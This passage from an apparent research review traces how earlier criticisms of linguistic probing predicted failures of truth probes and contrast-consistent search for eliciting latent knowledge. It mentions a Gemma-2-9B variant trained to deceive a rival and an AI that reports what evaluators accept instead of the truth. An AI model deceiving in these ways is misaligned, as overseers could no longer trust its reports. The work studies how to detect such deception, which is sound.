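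Judging by the October 2023 version of the paper, Belinkov's complaint about its engagement with the probing literature is fair, though Belinkov may have read an earlier version. The paper lists Belinkov's review, amnesic probing and *LEACE*, so a complaint about missing citations would not have been fair. However, its survey of approaches to interpretability has paragraphs on saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision), feature visualisation and mechanistic interpretability, but none on probing. A reader would learn that Zou and colleagues were applying ideas from cognitive neuroscience to language models, but not that linguists had spent years arguing about nearly the same method.

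Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the divide to historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to separate the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which was a real distinction in computer vision. When the same researchers turned to language models in 2021, others in that field had been studying internal representations since at least 2016 and running a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Reading lists in tutorials for newcomers often began with papers from 2021 or 2022, so someone who followed them would never reach the dispute over control tasks.

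One of their examples is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run. A popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Marks and Tegmark used the technique to decide which states to probe, and they cite both 2020 papers as well as the 2022 one, so the general complaint about newcomers doesn't apply to them here.

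Saphra and Wiegreffe are less fair to Marks and Tegmark elsewhere. They name Marks and Tegmark's work as a recent example of linear probing, then write that such probes inherit the older criticisms, including a lack of causal grounding. That is true of the method, but Marks and Tegmark had run a set of experiments to supply the causal evidence.

This history is also hard to apply to latent knowledge because Saphra and Wiegreffe are writing about mechanistic interpretability. They assign a paper to one community or the other by its lead authors' background and contacts, not by its methods. The researchers who looked for truth directions only partly overlap with the mechanistic interpretability community, and Zou and colleagues presented their approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

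Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023 that the newcomers' growing interest in academic conferences hadn't extended to the linguists' specialised venues. This was partly because the ACL's restrictions on preprints discouraged people who were used to posting results at once. The ACL has since changed that policy. Charities concerned with AI risk funded the newer field and students wanted to join it, which also pushed the groups together. Many linguists began to call their own work mechanistic, which Saphra and Wiegreffe treat partly as a response to those incentives.

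### Citations in the other direction

All six probing works first appeared before the ELK report came out in December 2021, so they could not have responded to it. Since then, the neglect has been partly mutual. The main text of Saphra and Wiegreffe's history discusses the alignment community's motives, funding and forums, but mentions neither the ELK report nor CCS. It divides recent linear probes into supervised and unsupervised ones, and its only unsupervised example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features. By then, CCS had been the best-known unsupervised truth probe for almost two years.

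Researchers have moved between probing and latent-knowledge work more readily than papers in one area have cited the other. Ravfogel, who developed iterative nullspace projection and worked on amnesic probing, later studied how truth directions arise during training. Tal Linzen, who had co-written the report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, also worked on that study.

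## Which earlier criticisms predicted which later failures

Reference lists show what safety researchers had read, but not whether the criticisms they missed would have helped them. To judge that, we need a rule for what counts as a prediction, because a warning as broad as "probes can mislead" fits any failure. Under a strict rule, a criticism predicted a failure if it meets three conditions:

- Someone published it before anyone found the failure.
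- It named a mechanism, meaning a specific way for a probe to go wrong.
- Later tests found that mechanism.

A match is close if all three conditions hold. It is partial if the criticism identified the right weak point but gave no mechanism, or a different one from what caused the failure. It is absent if the failure happened for reasons the criticism doesn't cover.

Belinkov's review of probing is a good checklist because it sorts the older criticisms into five shortcomings. Belinkov posted it in February 2021, ten months before the ELK report and almost two years before contrast-consistent search (CCS). Because the review summarises other people's work, the table also names the study that came closest to identifying the mechanism of each failure.

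| Shortcoming | Later failure that fits best | Nearest earlier study | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing comparisons and controls | Untrained probes scored about 75% on some of the easier CCS datasets | Zhang and Bowman, 2018 | Partial |
| Choice of classifier | Two linear probes agreed on honest answers and disagreed on deceptive ones | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Absent |
| No causal claim | Probe readings followed a persona's answers, which barely depended on them | Elazar and colleagues, 2020 | Close |
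| Datasets mistaken for tasks | Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones | Kumar and colleagues, 2022 | Close |
| Properties defined in advance | CCS sorted film reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" | None | Partial |

### Correlated features and unused ones

Belinkov noted that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task and that few people had studied how the choice of dataset affects a probe, but this is too general to count as a prediction. Kumar and colleagues supplied the mechanism in July 2022, when they proved that a probe may use a correlated feature even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Truth probes trained on affirmative statements seem to have learned such a feature. Kassner and Schütze had already shown in 2019 that BERT often ignores "not". Anyone who knew both papers could have designed the negation test in 2022, a year before Levinstein and Herrmann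 ran it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows the same mechanism in a purer form. A probe fitted only on an ally's questions can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, because the two match on those questions. On a rival's questions they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B rewarded for deceiving the rival, this probe's last-layer AUROC on the rival's questions was 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of question scored 1.000 for truth, though it also had about twice as many training examples.

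The causal criticism also closely matches a later failure, but it predicted only that a probe's accuracy wouldn't show whether a model uses what the probe finds, not that the model would ignore it. Belinkov cites a 2018 study in which researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states and improved its grammar on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, whereas Elazar and colleagues found properties that BERT didn't seem to use. Ghosh's experiment with a scholar from 1500 supports the critics' prediction.

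*Cognitive Dissonance* applies a similar caution to probes that are more accurate than a model's own answers. It argues that hidden knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap. The probe and the output predict in different ways and differ in calibration, apparently because the probe learned from many examples while the model answered without any.

Interventions can also miss information about truth that a model uses. Schouten and Bloem point out that the direction that best separates true statements from false ones may not be the direction in which the model's internal state must move to change its judgement. Shifting the state along a classifier's direction may therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses that information.

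### Baselines, classifiers and definitions

Belinkov advises researchers to set both upper and lower bounds on a probe's score. Burns and colleagues had an upper bound, the supervised probe, but no lower bound. Fabien Roger later supplied one in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Burns and colleagues also compared CCS with principal components, and Emmons (2023) credits them for this in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*.

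Zhang and Bowman's criticism only partly predicted the problem Roger found with "Discovering Latent Knowledge". Following the older advice would have meant looking for a baseline, but the mechanism was different. Zhang and Bowman's baseline exposed probes that memorise, whereas Roger's untrained probes couldn't memorise anything and scored well for other reasons.

The dispute over classifiers was mostly about complexity, with one side worried that a flexible probe would learn the task by itself. But truth probes failed even when they were linear. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two linear probes classified every held-out answer to the ally correctly under the same prompt. On the rival's questions, the probe fitted under that prompt had an AUROC of 0.080, while the probe carried over from another prompt had 0.986. A preference for simple probes couldn't have helped anyone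 choose between them, since both were linear and the same size.

The last shortcoming Belinkov lists, and the hardest to judge, is that researchers must decide in advance which property to probe for, which limits them to properties they have thought of and labelled, mostly in English. CCS replaces labels with a rule about consistency, but the rule doesn't define truth closely enough to get round this limit. Schouten and Bloem expect any yes/no property to be consistent in this way, and they found that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose contrast pairs didn't isolate a single feature. Belinkov was right that a probe needs a defined property, but the review doesn't explain what a probe would find without one. Farquhar and colleagues later showed that it tends to find whatever is most prominent.

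### Would a control task have exposed CCS?

Hewitt and Liang's control task can't be applied directly to CCS, because CCS has no training labels to randomise. Scoring its answers against random labels afterwards wouldn't help, because any set of yes-or-no answers would match about half of them.

Even a supervised truth probe would pass a control-task test too easily. Words from the training set recur in the test set, but a film review normally appears only once, so a probe that memorised a random label for it would gain nothing in testing. Its control accuracy would stay near 50% and its selectivity would look excellent. In the published version of the review, Belinkov added that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. For sentences, Belinkov recommends control datasets like the ones Ravichander and colleagues built.

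An adapted control would have to put the randomness into the text:

1. Toss a coin for each question, and add one of two irrelevant words to both halves of its contrast pair accordingly.
2. Train CCS as usual from many random starts.
3. Score each probe against the correct answers and then against the coin tosses, taking the better of the two labellings each time.
4. Train a supervised probe on the same hidden states, to check that the correct answers are still readable.

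The counterpart of selectivity is then

adapted selectivity = accuracy on the correct answers − accuracy on the added words.

A probe that reads only truth scores 100 − 50 = 50 points, and one that reads only the added word scores −50.

Farquhar and colleagues in effect ran this control with "Banana" and "Shed" a year after CCS appeared. Many of the CCS probes on Chinchilla would have scored about −50. They also tested T5, which Burns and colleagues had used, and described similar results beyond Chinchilla, so the control would probably have worked in 2022. Ravichander and colleagues had already supplied the idea with their random "c".

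A bad score would still have proved less than it seems to, because adding "Banana" changes the data. A probe that follows the word in the altered reviews may have followed sentiment in the originals, where CCS was accurate. The control shows only that the method doesn't specifically favour truth.

The adapted control would also miss most of the other problems with CCS:

| Problem | Would added words expose it? |
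|---|---|
| The probe follows the most prominent feature | Yes |
| The probe follows a character's stated opinion | Only if the researcher adds opinions instead of words |
| Untrained probes do nearly as well | No, this takes an untrained probe |
| The probe contradicts itself on new questions | No, this takes the loss on a test set |
| Training fails when most answers are alike | No, this takes an unbalanced training set |
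| The probe reads what people believe | No |

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* raised the problem of the unbalanced training set. The problem in the bottom row is the most serious for ELK, and no version of this control can fix it, because a researcher can randomly assign Alice's opinion of a film but not what people in general believe.

### Whose belief, and facts nobody can label

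Linguists had little reason to worry about whose view a probe was reading, because "run" in "they run daily" is a verb no matter who is speaking. A model's representation of truth may depend on the speaker, and a model that plays characters may represent several speakers' views. The critics would probably not have seen this in the models they studied. The flips that Lampinen and colleagues saw in long conversations were almost absent even in a 4-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than BERT. Safety researchers had foreseen part of the problem when Christiano and colleagues described the human simulator.

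The older literature also assumed that labels were available. Belinkov mentions that probing is limited to existing annotated datasets, but treats this as a practical problem that a linguist could fix by annotating more text. In ELK, nobody can write the missing labels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check answers about those three, but nobody measured the sunshine, so no reward can depend on it directly. An honest AI and one that reports what its evaluators would accept can therefore earn the same reward, like the two reporters in the SmartVault.

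Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee that the AI will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not cover strategies that look inside the model, so it does not rule out probes. But when researchers train a probe on labels, they select it only by its answers to questions that people can check, so much the same problem applies to the probe.

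### A precedent from image data

The closest precedent for the proof that consistency doesn't identify truth comes from research on disentangled representations, a field in which neither the linguists nor the designers of CCS worked. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to recover, without labels, the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and brightness. They proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data.

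Suppose size s and brightness t are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures of them:

a = (s + t)/√2 and b = (s − t)/√2.

The mixtures a and b are also independent, and both follow the same bell curve as s and t. An image generator that uses a and b can therefore produce the same images, equally often, as one that uses s and t, so no method can identify the real pair from the images alone. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a joint density, and shows that there are infinitely many such mixtures.

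Farquhar and colleagues' proof takes the same form as Locatello and colleagues', since it constructs a rival to the truth probe that has the same loss. But it covers only one loss function, while Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers every method that uses only the data. That theorem doesn't apply directly to CCS, which also uses the researcher's knowledge that truth flips within each contrast pair. Locatello and colleagues list known relations between examples as one way around their result.

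Under both theorems, a method may still succeed if it happens to favour the right answer and the data happen to suit it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says researchers should make such biases explicit. Burns and colleagues made a claim of this kind when they argued that truth is prominent in hidden states, but they presented consistency as the reason CCS works.

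The experiments are similar too. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random starts and settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also couldn't pick out the good models without labels. In the "Banana" experiment, CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights learned different features. Under the strict rule, this criticism predicted what went wrong with CCS better than anything in the probing literature did. It wasn't entirely new in 2018, because mathematicians working on signal separation had published a similar result in 1999.

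### The case against crediting the critics

The table of matches overstates how well the critics predicted later failures, because it pairs each warning with whichever failure fits best. With five broad warnings and dozens of experiments, some matches would occur by chance. A fairer test is whether a researcher could have used the warning to decide which experiment to run. The result of Kumar and colleagues meets this test, since it implies that researchers should look for examples where truth and a suspected feature disagree. Belinkov's remark about datasets does not, because it would have fitted just as well if truth probes had handled negation and failed on French.

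The critics also didn't predict probing's later successes. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from numbers to Spanish vocabulary, and Mallen and colleagues' probes transferred from easy, truthful answers to hard, untruthful ones. Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred better in more capable models, and they consider probing promising for eliciting latent knowledge. The closest Belinkov's review comes to a prediction is a 2021 finding that models need more training data to encode common-sense knowledge than to encode grammar. That might suggest that factual features develop late, but not that probes for them would transfer.

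Earlier critics said only that a good probe score leaves other explanations open, not that probes must fail. A critic who uses this as a defence must also accept less credit for predicting the later failures.

Even the best prediction was incomplete, because Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe will give a correlated feature some weight, but not how much. In tests by Bao and colleagues, whether probes worked on negated statements depended on the model. In tests by Poulis and colleagues, it depended on the layer. The balance between the general truth direction and the polarity direction seems to determine the outcome, but none of the earlier critics had pointed to it. A careful reader in 2022 could have known to test truth probes on negations, but could not have predicted the results.
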